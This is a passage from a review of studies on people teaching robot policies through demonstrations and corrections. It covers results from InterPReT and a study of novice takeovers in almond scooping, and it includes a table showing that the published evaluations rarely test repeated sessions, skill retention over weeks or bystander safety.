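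The policies differed more under other conditions. With InterPReT, average speed was 8.1 higher on new tracks, 8.5 higher from awkward starting positions and 11.0 higher when the actions included random errors. The 95% intervals were wide (1.8 to 14.4 on new tracks). When participants predicted how their policies would do on new tracks, the two groups' ratings did not differ reliably. They had stopped teaching based on what they saw on one track, and they could not tell how well the policy would do elsewhere. A policy therefore still needs a release test after its teacher is satisfied with it.

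The team also excluded one participant whose policy drove worse than a policy that only steered left. The exclusion is reasonable when comparing averages, but a company that lets customers teach its robots has to plan for customers whose teaching produces a policy that bad.

Corrections from novices can make a policy worse. In Smith and colleagues' study, training on novices' ordinary takeovers reduced success at scooping almonds to 0%, both for the initial policy and for one that experts had already improved. Blended corrections from the same novices improved both policies. After five rounds with experts, success reached 15% with ordinary takeovers and 50% with blending. The experts were two of the paper's authors and used a VR controller, while the novices used a SpaceMouse, so the device may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

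Easier controls and some training can help people teach robots. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students felt ready after less practice when guiding a robot arm by hand than when controlling it remotely. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) found that guidance improved novices' demonstrations, even on tasks they had not practised. Teaching can still take several attempts. Of the 16 participants in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), 14 had never taught a robot by demonstration, and some users went through more than four rounds of correction.

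### What published evaluations leave out

The table covers the main text of six of the studies above, all of which train policies on people's demonstrations or corrections. "Repeated sessions" means the team repeated the whole process of teaching and training with the same method.

| Study | Repeated sessions | Retention over weeks | Several operators | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankile and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
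| Smith and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gu and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Ai and colleagues | One task | No | Yes | No |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues (*InterPReT*) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only two of the six repeated the teaching, one of them on a single task. Without repeats, a good result may reflect one lucky session. Even fifty test runs of the final policy show only how reliable that policy is, not how reliably the method produces good policies.

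Three of the six studies had several operators. None of the six tested whether the robot kept its skills for weeks or how it behaved with a bystander within reach. *InterPReT* had no physical robot, so it could not have run the bystander test.

A team can check with little effort whether the robot retains its skills by repeating the same evaluation, without human takeovers, every few weeks. Each round should also test a stored version of the policy whose weights have not changed. If that version gets worse too, the cause is probably wear, a moved camera or different parts, and more training on corrections may only hide the problem.
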